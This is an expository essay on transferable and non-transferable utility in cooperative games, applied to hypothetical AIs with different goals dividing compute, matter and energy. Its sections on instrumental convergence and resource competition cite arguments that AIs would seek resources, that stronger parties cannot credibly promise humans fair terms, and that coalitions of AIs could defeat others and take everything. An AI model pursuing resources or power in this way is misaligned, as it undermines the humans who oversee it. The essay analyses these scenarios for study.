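# Non-transferable utility among AI systems with incommensurable goals

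## The division problem and what it means for utility to be transferable

Cooperative game theory studies what groups of players can obtain by acting together and how they might divide the proceeds. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, dates the field to 1944, when John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. Much of the field makes the simplifying assumption that players have something like money, which they can give one another in any amount and which each of them values at a constant rate. Game theorists call this transferable utility (TU). The general case, which drops this assumption, is called non-transferable utility (NTU), and it has different conditions for a stable agreement.

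The assumption matters if several AI systems with different terminal goals must divide compute, matter and energy among themselves. A terminal goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. All of the systems can use these resources, whatever their goals. It is less obvious that the resources work like money between them, since an AI that wants theorems proved and an AI that wants a record of every living species have no evident unit in common.

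### Three AIs and one pool

Three AIs, A, B and C, have different goals. A wants to prove theorems, B wants to record the genomes of living species, and C wants to map stars. All three projects run on compute, which comes in units. Each AI can secure 10 units alone, and any two that pool their machines and power supplies can secure 30. All three together can secure 48 in one version of the example and 42 in another, where the larger arrangement is harder to coordinate. The amount a group secures does not depend on what the AIs outside it do, and each AI cares only about how many units it gets for its own project.

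A coalition is any group of players who can act together, so three AIs can form seven coalitions: three singles, three pairs, and the grand coalition of all three. In both versions, the AIs produce the most by staying together. The grand coalition makes 42 or 48 units, depending on the version, compared with a total of 40 if the AIs split into a pair and a single, and 30 if all three work separately. In the MIT lecture notes *Cooperative Games*, Manea (2017) calls a game cohesive when the grand coalition can give every player at least as much as any split into smaller groups.

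A coalition blocks a proposal if, acting alone, it can make every member strictly better off. Suppose A, B and C have 48 units to divide, and a proposal gives 20 to A and 14 each to B and C. B and C would get 28 together but could make 30 on their own, so they block the proposal and take 15 each. An equal split gives each AI 16 and every pair 32, and no coalition can improve on that. The core is the set of feasible outcomes that no coalition can block. Francis Edgeworth described it in 1881 as "final settlements", as Serrano recounts, and Donald Gillies brought it into game theory in the 1950s.

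The core of the 48-unit game contains many divisions. A and B must get at least 30 between them, which leaves at most 18 for C, and the same limit applies to A and B individually. Any division in which nobody gets more than 18 is therefore in the core, such as 16 each, or 18, 18 and 12.

With 42 units, the same reasoning limits each AI to at most 12. Three such shares add up to at most 36, so every division of the 42 units gives some pair a reason to leave. Suppose the AIs start with 14 each. A and B leave and take 15 each, which leaves C with 10. C can then offer A 17 units and keep 13, since A and C also make 30 together. That leaves B with 10, so B can offer C an even split at 15. The offers can continue for as long as the AIs are free to make them, and meanwhile the three produce 40 units instead of 42.

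How serious an empty core is depends on how the bargaining works. Manea describes a model by Perry and Reny in which any player may at any time propose a coalition and a split of what it can secure. A proposal binds once every member accepts it, and a later proposal can replace it only if it includes every member of that coalition. In a stationary equilibrium of this bargaining, players respond only to who is still present and what is on the table. Perry and Reny showed that every such equilibrium ends in the core, so the 42-unit game, whose core is empty, has none. In the 48-unit game, every core division is the outcome of some stationary equilibrium. AIs that kept track of who had broken which promise might still hold the 42-unit arrangement together, so an empty core strongly suggests that an arrangement will fail but does not prove it.

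### Balanced collections

Three AIs can form few enough coalitions to check by inspection, but twenty can form more than a million, so a general test helps. The test uses balanced collections, which are sets of coalitions with non-negative weights such that, for each player, the weights of the coalitions containing that player add up to 1.

Manea interprets the weights as time. Each player has one unit of time to distribute among its coalitions, and a coalition with weight 1/2 runs half the time, with all its members present, and produces half its full-time output. If each of the three pairs has a weight of 1/2, A spends half its time with B and half with C, and B and C also split their time equally between their two partners. The weights can differ. In a four-player example from Shapley and Shubik's *On Market Games* (1968), player 1 spends a third of its time with each of the other players,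 and those three spend their remaining two thirds working together.

Olga Bondareva in 1963 and Lloyd Shapley in 1967 proved the theorem that now carries both their names. Write v(S) for the total that coalition S can secure, N for the set of all players and w(S) for the weight on S. A TU game has a non-empty core if and only if every balanced collection satisfies

Σ w(S) · v(S) ≤ v(N).

In other words, the grand coalition must produce at least as much as any timetable of smaller coalitions. For the three pairs, the left side is ½ · 30 + ½ · 30 + ½ · 30 = 45, so the condition holds with a pool of 48 but not with a pool of 42.

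| Balanced collection | Weights | Units it requires |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C each alone | 1, 1, 1 | 30 |
| One AI alone, the other two as a pair | 1, 1 | 40 |
| The three pairs | ½, ½, ½ | 45 |

Shapley and Shubik note that it suffices to test the minimal balanced collections, which contain no smaller balanced collection. If merging separate coalitions never loses output, one can also skip every collection that contains two coalitions without a common member. For three players, that leaves only the collection of three pairs, so 45 is the exact threshold. At 45, the core contains only one division, 15 to each player.

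One half of the proof is short. If nobody blocks a division with shares a, b and c, then a + b, a + c and b + c are each at least 30. Adding half of each inequality shows that a + b + c is at least 45, because each share appears twice at half weight. The same method works for any balanced collection, because each player's weights sum to 1.

Manea proves the converse with linear programming. By the duality theorem, the smallest total payout that would satisfy every coalition at once equals the largest total that any timetable can produce. If the grand coalition makes at least that much, it can satisfy every coalition.

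Cornet and Pintér (2026), in *On the Nonemptiness of the Core*, derive the theorem from the result in finance that a consistent linear valuation of assets exists exactly when the market offers no arbitrage, meaning no riskless profit from repackaging. The 42-unit game resembles an arbitrage because the full-time participation of A, B and C is worth 42 units as one bundle but 45 when split among the three pairs, each working half-time. A core division amounts to a valuation of the AIs in which their values add up to the value of the whole and the members of each coalition together get at least what that coalition is worth. No such valuation exists here. Cornet and Pintér's version also covers infinitely many players, provided that the coalitions' values have a lower bound, a condition that is unnecessary with finitely many players.

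Both halves of the proof add one AI's units to another's. This is valid if the units are what each AI cares about and any of them can receive the units. Without a common currency, one direction of the result still holds. By Scarf's 1967 theorem, a suitably restated balance condition guarantees a nonempty core.

### A number or a set

Formally, a TU game describes each coalition S by one number, v(S), while an NTU game describes it by a set, V(S), of every combination of payoffs its members can reach together. Serrano presents V(S) as the basic notion and TU as the special case where this set contains exactly the combinations that add up to v(S) or less. For A and B in the example, the set is every pair of shares (a, b) with a + b ≤ 30.

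The total of 30 no longer describes what A and B can achieve together if the machines they build are specialised. Suppose 18 of the 30 units can run only A's theorem prover and the other 12 can run only B's sequencing software. The total is still 30, but A and B can no longer get 15 each. V(AB) is now a rectangle with its corner at (18, 12), and anyone who reasoned from the total would credit A and B with threats they cannot carry out.

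A curved set of reachable utilities does not by itself show that utility is non-transferable. Manea considers two consumers who each own one unit of a single good and whose utility is the square root of what they consume. Their reachable utilities lie on a quarter circle, u₁² + u₂² = 2, so the sum of their utilities depends on how they divide the good. Squaring both utilities turns the curve into a straight line. This doesn't change how either consumer ranks sure amounts, and blocking depends only on those rankings, so the same divisions remain stable. The test is whether some choice of scales, one per player, straightens the frontiers of all coalitions at once, and no choice does so for the specialised machines.

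If the players also choose among gambles, their utilities can't be rescaled freely. For example, a consumer with square-root utility prefers one unit for certain to an even chance of two units or none. Squaring that utility gives the two options equal expected utility, so the squared utility no longer represents the consumer's preferences.

### Two assumptions behind one name

Kaneko and Wooders, in *Utility Theories in Cooperative Games*, take the assumption apart. One part is a rule of the game: players may make side payments, that is, transfer some good on top of whatever joint plan they carry out. The other part is a fact about preferences: each player's utility is linear in the thing paid. If x is the joint plan and m is the amount that player i receives (negative if i pays), the condition is

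Uᵢ(x, m) = uᵢ(x) + m.

Kaneko and Wooders reserve the name "transferable utility" for this condition on preferences, but the term more commonly covers both parts. For example, *Linear Production Games with Non-transferable Utilities* (Martínez Mori and Toriello, 2026) describes TU as the presence of a divisible, tradeable commodity that all players value linearly.

Linearity means that the amount an AI would give up for a change of plan does not depend on how much it already has. Suppose A and B must choose a site for their shared data centre. A would give up 4 units of compute to have it in the north, and B would give up 3 to have it in the south. If these figures hold however the two divide their compute, the north is the efficient site, A can compensate B, and a single total describes what they can achieve together. Now suppose A would give up 4 units when it has a lot of compute but only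 1 when it has little. Then the efficient site depends on who holds the compute. A and B can still make transfers, but they cannot first maximise a total and then divide it, because the division helps determine which site is efficient.

The opposite case, linear preferences without payments, is common in politics. Kaneko and Wooders describe three voters who choose between two alternatives by majority. The first alternative is worth 10 to voters 1 and 2 and nothing to voter 3. The second is worth 15 to voter 3 and nothing to the others. If the voters may pay one another, they can reach any split of 20, such as 5, 5 and 10. If the rules forbid payments, the only possible results are 10, 10 and 0 or 0, 0 and 15. The voters' preferences are the same either way, so a ban on transfers, or a physical obstacle to them, rules out the TU case even when preferences are linear.

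For human players, economists usually defend linearity as an approximation. Kaneko and Wooders argue that it is reasonable when payments are small compared with what each player owns, and they recommend the NTU framework otherwise. This defence is of little help to A, B and C, who are dividing the whole pool, so the payments are as large as the holdings. If their utilities are linear in compute, that must be because of what they want and how compute serves it. They also cannot drop linearity and keep unrestricted transfers of utility, because Aumann (1960), in *Linearity of unrestrictedly transferable utilities*, proved that the two assumptions are equivalent with three or more players, though not with two.

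### Transfer without comparison

Transferable utility requires only that each AI's utility change at a constant rate as compute moves between them. Suppose each unit of compute yields A two theorems and B three genomes. If A gives B one unit, A loses two theorems and B gains three genomes; with ten units, A loses 20 theorems and B gains 30 genomes. Neither AI has to decide whether three genomes are worth more than two theorems. No welfare flows from A to B, and nobody has to measure one AI's welfare against the other's, although the term "transferable utility" suggests both.

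The definition of v(S) often takes the form of a maximum of a sum of utilities. Kaneko and Wooders show that this sum is only a way of describing the coalition's Pareto frontier, the outcomes from which no member can gain without another losing. It does not mean that the coalition pursues its members' total happiness. Each term measures, in units of the transferable good, how much one player would give up for the plan. The core does not rely on total happiness either, because A and B each decide whether to block by comparing their own share with their own alternative.

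Martin Shubik's *Measurable, Transferable, Comparable Utility and Money* (1966) had already treated whether utility is measurable, comparable between people and transferable as three separate problems, and gave cases in which utility has one of these properties without another. In one case, two people both value a second good at a constant rate, so they can trade in it without difficulty. But an instruction to maximise their joint utility doesn't settle who gets what, because the answer depends on the units chosen for each person's utility. With one choice of units, the maximum gives everything to the second person. Multiplying the first person's utility by 100 changes none of that person's preferences, but the maximum then gives everything to the first.

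His reverse case is an inherited painting. Two heirs agree, on a scale they both accept, that it is worth 100 to one and 80 to the other. They are not allowed to sell it, cutting it in half would ruin it, they live too far apart to take turns, and neither has the money to buy the other out. They can toss a coin, which gives them expected values of 50 and 40, but they cannot give the painting to the heir who values it more and share the gain. The problem is NTU because the heirs cannot transfer utility, even though they can fully compare it.

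Comparisons of utility between parties do enter when someone wants to pick a single division from the many in a core, especially a fair one. Shapley (1967) held in *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games* that a theory of value for bargaining needs to account for how badly the parties want things as well as what they want, and that negotiation makes such differences comparable between persons. In the 48-unit game, the claim that 16 each is the fair result goes beyond stability because it treats a unit in A's hands as equivalent to a unit in C's, an equivalence the core does not require.

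### What "incommensurable" can mean

This bears on the claim that different AIs have incommensurable goals. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, remarks that philosophers have used the word for a "jumble of loosely related ideas". Three of these ideas are easy to confuse in the case of A, B and C.

In the weakest sense of "incommensurable", the AIs just want different things. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) analyses agents that each have their own values and utility function and look for a compromise. It tests the compromise by checking whether some subgroup could do better by leaving it. Such differences make a division necessary, and they are compatible with transferable utility. In the original example, the AIs have three unrelated goals and can pass units freely to one another.

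A stronger claim is that the goals are incommensurable in the strict sense, meaning that there is no common scale for weighing one agent's gain against another's. A and B can each rank any two outcomes, but their rankings don't determine an exchange rate between theorems and genomes.

The third idea is that a single agent's preferences may be incomplete, meaning that they leave some pairs of outcomes unranked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* illustrates this with Joseph Raz's example of someone choosing between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, but they do not seem equally good either. If they were, a slightly better legal career would beat the musical one, and it does not seem to. Some critics hold that such options do have a ranking, but that it is vague or hard to know. If the argument succeeds, no single utility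 function represents the chooser's preferences. An AI's own goals could leave outcomes unranked in this way even if it had no rivals.

Incomplete preferences are a problem whether a game is described by v(S) or V(S), because both usually record utilities. Border, in *A Core Existence Theorem for Games Without Ordered Preferences*, points out that the usual core depends on players having utility functions. He instead describes each coalition by the physical outcomes it can bring about and applies the players' preferences directly to those outcomes. Martins-da-Rocha and Yannelis (2025), in *Non-emptiness of the alpha-core*, prove that balanced games still have a stable outcome under quite general conditions, even if preferences are neither complete nor transitive. Their result is for the alpha-core, a version of the core in which a coalition counts only on what it can secure against the worst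 response by outsiders.

Of the three ideas, only the lack of a common scale bears on the TU/NTU distinction, and only in one sense. A common scale could be a measure of welfare that lets an observer rank A's theorem against B's genome, or a good that both AIs accept in payment at a constant rate. TU needs the good but not the measure. A and B can therefore bargain over compute as two people bargain over cash, even if theorems and genomes have no common measure of worth. This requires that units of compute can pass between them and that each AI would always give up the same number of units for the same change in the joint plan.

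## The case that resources serve as a common currency

The case for treating resources as a currency between A, B and C starts from the claim that nearly any goal is easier to achieve with more compute, matter and energy.

### Useful for almost any goal

At a 2008 conference on artificial general intelligence, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that even a robot built only to play chess would try to gather resources unless its designers took great care (transcript published as *AGI-08 Talk*, 2009). Space, time, free energy and matter would all help it play more or better chess, and they would help with almost every other goal too.

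Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called the general idea the instrumental convergence thesis. The thesis is that some intermediate aims improve an agent's chances of success across a wide range of terminal goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He argued that acquiring resources is one such aim because mature technology could process basic matter and energy to serve almost any goal. An AI could use resources to run faster or longer, or to build backups and defences. Even an AI that cared only about its home planet could use the rest of the cosmos to work out better uses for that planet and to protect it.

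There is also a simpler reason to expect AIs to accept more compute. An AI with 15 units can do whatever it could do with 14 and leave the last unit idle. Unless storage is costly or the AI objects to owning things, it is at least as well off with 15.

Philosophers still disagree about how much the thesis predicts. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, asks whether pursuing power would be rational for an agent under most randomly drawn terminal goals. He finds some truth in the claim, but he also proves that no one can rank all of an agent's options by power without information about its goals. More compute is better than less, but whether a thousand chips are better than a megawatt of electricity may depend on the agent's goals.

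*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) distinguishes pursuing power to some degree from pursuing it to a catastrophic degree. For example, most people pursue money, but few rob banks to get it. The common-currency view requires only that AI systems pursue power to some degree, since A has to prefer 15 units of resources to 14 but doesn't have to want everything.

None of this makes utility transferable, because an AI can want more of a resource while valuing each additional unit less than the last.

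### Dividing by the likely outcome of a fight

Contributors to online forums about AI have argued that sufficiently rational AIs would never go to war, because war destroys resources that they all value. If two AIs agree on how a war would probably end, they can divide their resources to match that outcome and keep what the war would have destroyed.

Suppose A and B hold 100 units of resources between them. A war would destroy 20, the winner would take the other 80, and A would win with probability 0.6. On average, A would end up with 48 units and B with 32. If they split the 100 units 60 to 40 instead, A would get 12 more units than it would expect from war, and B would get 8 more.

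This calculation assumes that each AI cares about its average number of units. Suppose instead that each AI's utility is the square of its units, as might happen if large projects accomplish more per unit than small ones. A would then need about 62 guaranteed units to give up the war, and B would need about 51. These total more than 100, so no fixed split satisfies both. But both would do better to draw lots for all 100 units, with a 0.6 chance for A, than to fight. Each AI has the same chance of winning as in the war, and the prize is larger, so both prefer the lottery as long as they prefer 100 units to 80. One forum proposal works this way. The AIs would simulate a war, or fight over 1% of the universe, and bind themselves in advance to accept the result.

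The argument assumes that the parties can reach an agreement and bind themselves to it. The political scientist James Fearon traced wars between rational states to private information and to the states' inability to make credible promises. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) applies the problem of credible promises to humans and AI. A party that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms, so the weaker party may prefer to act while it still can.

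Payments can prevent a war even without binding agreements. Corchón and a co-author (2009) modelled two fully informed countries and found that a transfer, usually from the richer country to the poorer one, avoids war in many cases. Transfers fail if resources are very unequal or if war is cheap enough. Forum writers reply that superintelligent AIs would find ways to verify each other's claims and commit to a deal, but this is a prediction about technology that doesn't follow from the value of resources.

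Even with perfect verification, the argument covers only two parties. Suppose any two of A, B and C could defeat the third without using up any resources and take all 48 units. To keep every pair from doing so, a division must give each pair at least 48 units. Since each party belongs to two pairs, this would require 72 units in total, so the core is empty. Kaneko and Wooders describe the same structure in a game where three people divide a dollar by majority vote. Any two voters can take the whole dollar, so whatever the division, some pair can do better. With a common currency, A, B and C can measure what each coalition can do, but they are not guaranteed to reach an agreement.

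### Different scales for the same units

The simplest mathematical argument for a currency applies when each AI turns compute into its goal at a constant rate. Suppose again that a unit of compute yields two theorems for A and three genomes for B, and that it yields five star positions for C. If xᵢ is the number of units that AI i receives and aᵢ is its rate, then

uᵢ = aᵢ · xᵢ.

A and B can secure 30 units of resources together, so they can reach any combination of theorems (u_A) and genomes (u_B) that satisfies u_A/2 + u_B/3 ≤ 30. The frontier is a straight line, but utility does not transfer one for one, because moving one unit of resources from A to B means 2 fewer theorems and 3 more genomes.

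Dividing each AI's utility by its own rate fixes this, because u_A/2, u_B/3 and u_C/5 are the numbers of units that A, B and C receive. The same three divisors work for every coalition, so the rescaled game is the original TU game.

Measuring utility in units of the resource works even if the AIs choose among gambles, because dividing a utility function by a positive constant leaves every preference unchanged. Subtracting a constant doesn't change preferences either, so a fixed starting amount makes no difference. If A already has 1,000 theorems, its utility is 1,000 + 2x_A, and subtracting 1,000 and then dividing by 2 gives x_A, the number of units.

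The weak point is the assumption of a constant rate. A may prove the easy theorems first and need more compute for each later one, while B may run out of well-preserved specimens.

### Why diminishing returns leave the core unchanged

With a single resource, the core doesn't depend on a constant rate. Suppose the utility of AI i is fᵢ(xᵢ), where xᵢ is its share of the resource and fᵢ is any strictly increasing function, which can differ between AIs. As before, coalition S can secure v(S) units and divide them among its members however it likes.

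Take any proposed division x. Coalition S blocks it if the members can find another division, y, of their own v(S) units such that

fᵢ(yᵢ) > fᵢ(xᵢ) for every member i.

Because each fᵢ always rises, this holds exactly when yᵢ > xᵢ for every member. If such a division exists, the proposal gives the members less than v(S) in total, because the yᵢ sum to at most v(S). Conversely, if the proposal gives them less than v(S), they can leave and give each member xᵢ plus an equal share of the surplus, which makes every member strictly better off. The coalition can therefore block in utilities exactly when it can block in units, so the core contains the same divisions whatever the shapes of the fᵢ.

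| Utility from x units | 14 units | 15 units | 16 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: x | 14 | 15 | 16 |
| Square root: √x | 3.74 | 3.87 | 4.00 |
| Logarithm: ln x | 2.64 | 2.71 | 2.77 |

In the 48-unit game, an equal split gives each AI 16 units, while a pair that leaves has only 30 units to share, or 15 each. Every utility function in the table is lower at 15 than at 16, and no other split of the 30 units gives both members more than 16. In the 42-unit game, the equal share is 14 and every function is higher at 15, so any pair has a reason to leave. Both results hold even if A has linear returns, B square-root returns and C logarithmic returns, and the Bondareva–Shapley threshold remains 45 units.

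That test should use units of compute, not utilities. Suppose A's utility from x units is x, while B and C each get √x. With a pool of 30 units per pair, the largest sum of utilities is 30.25 for either pair that includes A and about 7.75 for B and C. With a pool of 42, it is 42.5 for all three. Half the sum of the three pairs' values is about 34.1, which is less than 42.5, so the game appears to have a stable division. But reaching 42.5 requires giving nearly all the compute to A, and the test assumes that A can then transfer utility to B and C one for one. A can transfer only compute, and each additional unit is worth less to them than the last. Measured in units, satisfying all three pairs requires 45, and the AIs have only 42, so no division is stable.

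Gambles don't affect the result if returns are constant or diminishing. An AI with such returns likes getting the average of a gamble for certain at least as much as the gamble, so a coalition gains nothing by drawing lots. With increasing returns, drawing lots can help. If each AI's utility is the square of its units and the three draw lots for all 42, each has a one-in-three chance of a utility of 42² = 1,764, which is worth 588 on average. A pair that leaves can do no better than draw lots for its 30 units, which gives the two members a combined average of 900. This is less than the 1,176 they expect together from the three-way draw, so they stay. The 42-unit game then has a stable agreement, as long as the losers cannot back out after the draw.

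The proof also assumes that an AI's utility depends only on its own share. Mohseni's model divides one unit of resources between humans and an AI. The AI's output is proportional to its share as long as humans receive enough to maintain their labour, institutions and infrastructure. Below that level, the AI keeps only a fraction of its productivity. Suppose the humans need a fifth of the resources and the AI is half as productive without them. With 80% of the resources, its output is 0.8 of the maximum, but with 90% it is only 0.45. An AI that always wants more output would therefore turn down the extra tenth. The same could happen among A, B and C if one of them maintained the others' power supply.

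### AIs that have enough

The requirement that more is always better also matters. Suppose each AI can use at most 14 units, so its utility equals the number of units it receives, up to a maximum of 14. With a pool of 42, an equal split gives every AI all it can use. A and B could still leave and take 15 units each, but neither would be better off. No coalition can block the equal split, so the core is no longer empty.

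The split is robust, since no AI can gain from any other arrangement. Some wasteful divisions are also stable, such as 10 units for A, 14 for B and 18 for C. A could use 4 more, but its only possible partners already have all they can use, and a group can block a division only if every member would be strictly better off. If a partner would join whenever it lost nothing, A and C could leave with 15 units each. The division would then be unstable, because A would gain and C would still have enough.

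Bostrom gives a reason to doubt that an AI would ever have enough resources. He imagines an AI whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it had made them, it could use more resources to check that there were 32 and that they met the specification, and then check again. Each check would be worth much less than the last, but the AI would continue as long as no other action had higher expected utility.

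Whether the core is empty can depend on whether an extra unit brings a tiny benefit or none. If a fifteenth unit is worth even a billionth as much to each AI as the fourteenth, each AI's utility always rises with more units, so the proof applies and the core of the 42-unit game is empty again. But the AIs' behaviour might hardly change, because any small delay or risk in leaving would outweigh so small a gain. An empty core is therefore weak evidence of how hard such AIs would push for a better deal.

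Mohseni relies on the stronger premise that AIs have insatiable goals. This means that as an AI becomes more capable, the value it gets from another unit of resources grows without bound relative to the value humans would get from it. He notes that Omohundro and Bostrom argue for only part of this premise, that more resources promote almost any open-ended goal. The growth in the value of those resources is a separate assumption. The common-currency view requires only that an additional unit always has some value, which is much easier to defend.

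### When there is more than one resource

The one-resource proof is the strongest argument for a common currency, but AIs would also need to choose joint plans, divide several kinds of resources and build things they all use. Economists have worked out exactly when utility remains transferable in these settings.

The best-known condition for transferable utility is that each party's utility is linear in the resource used for payments. It takes the form u(plan) + m, where m is the amount of that resource, and economists call it quasi-linear utility. *Is utility transferable?* (Cherchye, Demuynck and De Rock, 2015) calls the implications "strong and unrealistic" for households. Someone with quasi-linear utility spends every additional pound on the same good and is neutral towards risk. An AI with such a goal would be indifferent between 10 units of the resource for certain and an even chance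 of 20 or none.

Each AI also needs enough of the resource to make its transfers. In the data-centre example, A has to give B at least 3 units to get the northern site. If A has only 2 units to spare, it cannot compensate B, even though both have quasi-linear utility. Kaneko and Wooders warn that large coalitions may need transfers larger than individual members can make. The simple total v(S) does not account for these limits.

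Bergstrom and Varian (1985), in *When Do Market Games Have Transferable Utility?*, found the condition for an economy in which people trade several goods and each person consumes their own share. Subject to some technical conditions, utility is transferable if and only if preferences have the Gorman polar form. This is a condition on indirect utility, the most utility that someone can get from a budget mᵢ at given prices p:

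vᵢ(p, mᵢ) = α(p) · mᵢ + βᵢ(p).

The factor α(p) is the value of an additional unit of budget. It can change with prices, but at any given prices it must be the same for everyone, whatever their budget. The term βᵢ(p) can differ from person to person. Everyone therefore spends additional budget on the same mix of goods, although their basic needs may differ. The "only if" half of the result is local. According to the published review of *When do market games have transferable utility?*, if utility is transferable near some efficient allocation, preferences must have this form near the prices that support that allocation.

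Suppose A and B divide 30 chips and 30 units of energy. A needs 5 chips before it can prove anything, and B needs 5 units of energy before it can sequence anything. Meeting these needs leaves 25 chips and 25 units of energy. Each AI's utility is the square root of the product of the chips and energy it receives from this remainder. An efficient division gives each AI as many of the remaining chips as units of energy, so the two utilities always add up to 25. Utility is therefore fully transferable between A and B, even though they have different goals and different needs.

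Now suppose that A spends 80% of any additional budget on chips and B spends 80% on energy. The Gorman condition fails, because a rise in the price of energy reduces the value of B's budget more than the value of A's. Resources can still serve as a currency if every coalition can convert chips into energy and back at the same fixed rate. Any collection of resources then has a single value, and each AI wants a larger budget. The one-resource proof applies to these budgets, so the difference in spending no longer affects the core. Bostrom's point about mature technology is relevant here, because the more freely AIs can turn one resource into another, the less it matters that they want different ones.

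### Things that everyone uses

A shared power plant or a library of algorithms does not fit into this picture, because several AIs can use it at once. Chiappori and Gugl (2020), in *Transferable utility and demand functions*, extend the condition to such goods. Let X stand for the shared goods and ρᵢ for the budget that AI i has left to spend on itself. Utility is transferable if and only if suitable scales exist on which

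vᵢ(X, p, ρᵢ) = α(X, p) · ρᵢ + βᵢ(X, p).

The shared goods can make private budgets more productive, but only by the same factor for every AI. The AIs can still differ in how much they value the shared goods themselves, through βᵢ. Without shared goods, the condition reduces to the Gorman polar form. With only one private resource, it reduces to generalised quasi-linear utility, α(X) · xᵢ + βᵢ(X).

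Suppose two AIs, A and B, have 30 units of compute between them and can spend 12 on a cooling plant, which leaves 18. Without the plant, each unit is worth 1 to either AI. If the plant doubles this value for both, their utilities add up to 36 with the plant and 30 without it, so they should build it regardless of how they divide the compute. But suppose the plant doubles the value of a unit for A and raises it by only half for B. If A holds all the compute, the plant raises its utility from 30 to 36. If B holds it all, the plant lowers its utility from 30 to 27. Whether they should build the plant then depends on how they divide the compute.

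Transferable utility rules out disputes over how much of a shared good to provide, but the absence of such disputes does not prove that utility is transferable. Chiappori and Gugl construct preferences for which every efficient division includes the same amount of the shared good, yet the rate at which one person's utility can be exchanged for another's changes with the prices of private goods. No single pair of utility scales keeps that rate constant at all prices, so utility is not transferable.

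| Setting | Utility | What each AI's goal must look like |
|---|---|---|
| One divisible resource, for the core only | Any increasing f(xᵢ) | It depends only on the AI's own share, and more is always better |
| A joint plan and one resource for payments | uᵢ(plan) + mᵢ | The resource has a constant value at any level of wealth and risk, and the AI has enough to pay |
| Several private resources at market prices | α(p) · mᵢ + βᵢ(p) | Additional budget goes on the same mix of resources as for every other AI |
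| Private and shared resources | α(X, p) · ρᵢ + βᵢ(X, p) | In addition, shared resources raise the value of a private budget by the same factor for every AI |

Researchers can check these conditions without asking anyone about their utility. Chiappori and Gugl propose estimating how each person's purchases change with their private budget, holding the shared goods fixed. If the conditions hold, the relationship should be a straight line with the same slope for everyone. Cherchye and his co-authors devised a test for generalised quasi-linear utility that needs only a household's total purchases and the prices it paid. They also proved that a household that passes buys as a single person with one utility function would. Some forum writers expect rational AIs to merge into one system with a combined goal. If their utilities are transferable, they would acquire resources like a single system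 even without merging.

Chiappori and Gugl conclude that the main drawback of assuming transferable utility is that it limits how much people's preferences can differ. In one standard model of demand, individuals can have different minimum needs for private goods, but they must divide the rest of their spending in the same way and have the same minimum needs for shared goods. For AIs, this limit applies to the resources they demand rather than to their final goals, so incommensurable goals do not by themselves violate it. A theorem prover and a genome sequencer that run on the same hardware may need chips and energy in nearly the same proportions. Two AIs that both try to prove theorems may need very different machines if one searches for proofs by brute force and the other runs a large neural network.

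## The case that AIs with different goals have no common currency

The proof that diminishing returns leave the core unchanged covers only one resource, but compute, matter and energy are three. People who think AIs with different goals have no common currency start from this gap. They argue that the resources have no fixed exchange rate, that the payments would be too large for every unit to be worth the same, that some goals leave an AI with nothing to pay with, and that a payment can arm its recipient.

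### An exchange rate that moves

Suppose two AIs, A and B, have 30 chips and 30 units of energy to divide. With c chips and e units of energy, A gets a utility of c^0.8 · e^0.2 and B gets c^0.2 · e^0.8, so A mostly needs chips and B mostly needs energy. At an efficient division, both would be willing to swap chips for energy at the same rate, since otherwise they could both gain from a trade.

That rate depends on how the resources are divided. If A has nearly everything, a chip is worth about 4 units of energy. If each AI has 24 units of the resource it needs more and 6 of the other, a chip is worth 1 unit of energy. If B has nearly everything, a chip is worth about a quarter of a unit. A debt of 5 chips could therefore be worth anywhere from about 1.25 to about 20 units of energy, depending on the division that the debt is meant to help settle.

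In the standard model that Kaneko and Wooders describe, money avoids this problem. It is a separate good that buys things outside the game, and every player has enough that they never run out. But if A, B and C are dividing everything that exists, there is nothing outside the game for money to buy.

The best reply is that AIs could turn one resource into another. Suppose any coalition can make a chip from 2 units of energy, or recover a unit of energy from 2 chips. Nobody would then give more than 2 units of energy for a chip or accept less than half a unit for one, so the highest possible exchange rate is 4 times the lowest instead of 16 times. Mature technology might close the remaining gap, but that helps less if AIs bargain before they have it. Some conversions may also stay lopsided, since energy can run a chip factory but scrapping the chips recovers very little of that energy.

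### Payments as large as the holdings

Kaneko and Wooders defend linear utility only for payments small relative to wealth. Suppose A and B must choose a number format for their shared computers. A's utility is the square root of its compute, plus 1 if they choose the format that suits its software. With 10,000 units of compute, A would give up to 199 units for its preferred format. Gaining or losing 100 units beforehand would change that amount by only about 1 unit, so the amount A would give up is nearly constant across small deals.

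But with 25 units, A would give up only 9. If A and B are dividing the whole pool, A might end up with anywhere from 25 to 10,000 units, so it might be willing to give up between 9 and 199 for the format. If B would always give up 50 units for the other format, the efficient choice depends on how many units A has, as it did for the data-centre site.

Dividing the pool through many small deals doesn't solve this. The price is nearly constant within each deal, but every deal changes the holdings the next one starts from.

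A better reply is that some AIs may not need the approximation. If A proves two theorems with each unit of compute, however much it has, and the format is worth 100 theorems to it, then A would give up 50 units for the format whether it had 60 or 10,000. This holds when a plan's benefit is fixed. But a format that makes A's software 1% faster is worth about 1% of A's compute, so the amount A would give up still grows with its holdings. Constant returns therefore provide a common currency only for some joint plans, unless the improvement speeds up every AI by the same factor, which is the case that Chiappori and Gugl's condition allows.

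The one-resource proof, which involves no joint plan, also holds however large the stakes are.

### Goals with nothing left to pay with

Some goals concern the state of the whole world. Suppose one AI, D, wants no star in the galaxy ever to be enclosed in solar collectors, and another, E, wants every star enclosed. They cannot each have a separate share of the result, and D counts any success by E as a loss.

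Parties who must share one outcome can still have transferable utility if they also value something they can give each other. A and B could choose one site for their data centre because the loser could take compute instead. But D wants compute only to protect stars. Until a binding agreement settles what happens to every star, D values compute because it could help D resist E. After that, D has no use for more compute, so E cannot offer it as compensation for a worse agreement.

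The difficulty is that D allows no exceptions. Many goals about the world are easier to satisfy. If D wanted as many stars as possible left alone and E wanted as many as possible enclosed, they could divide the stars as they would any other resource.

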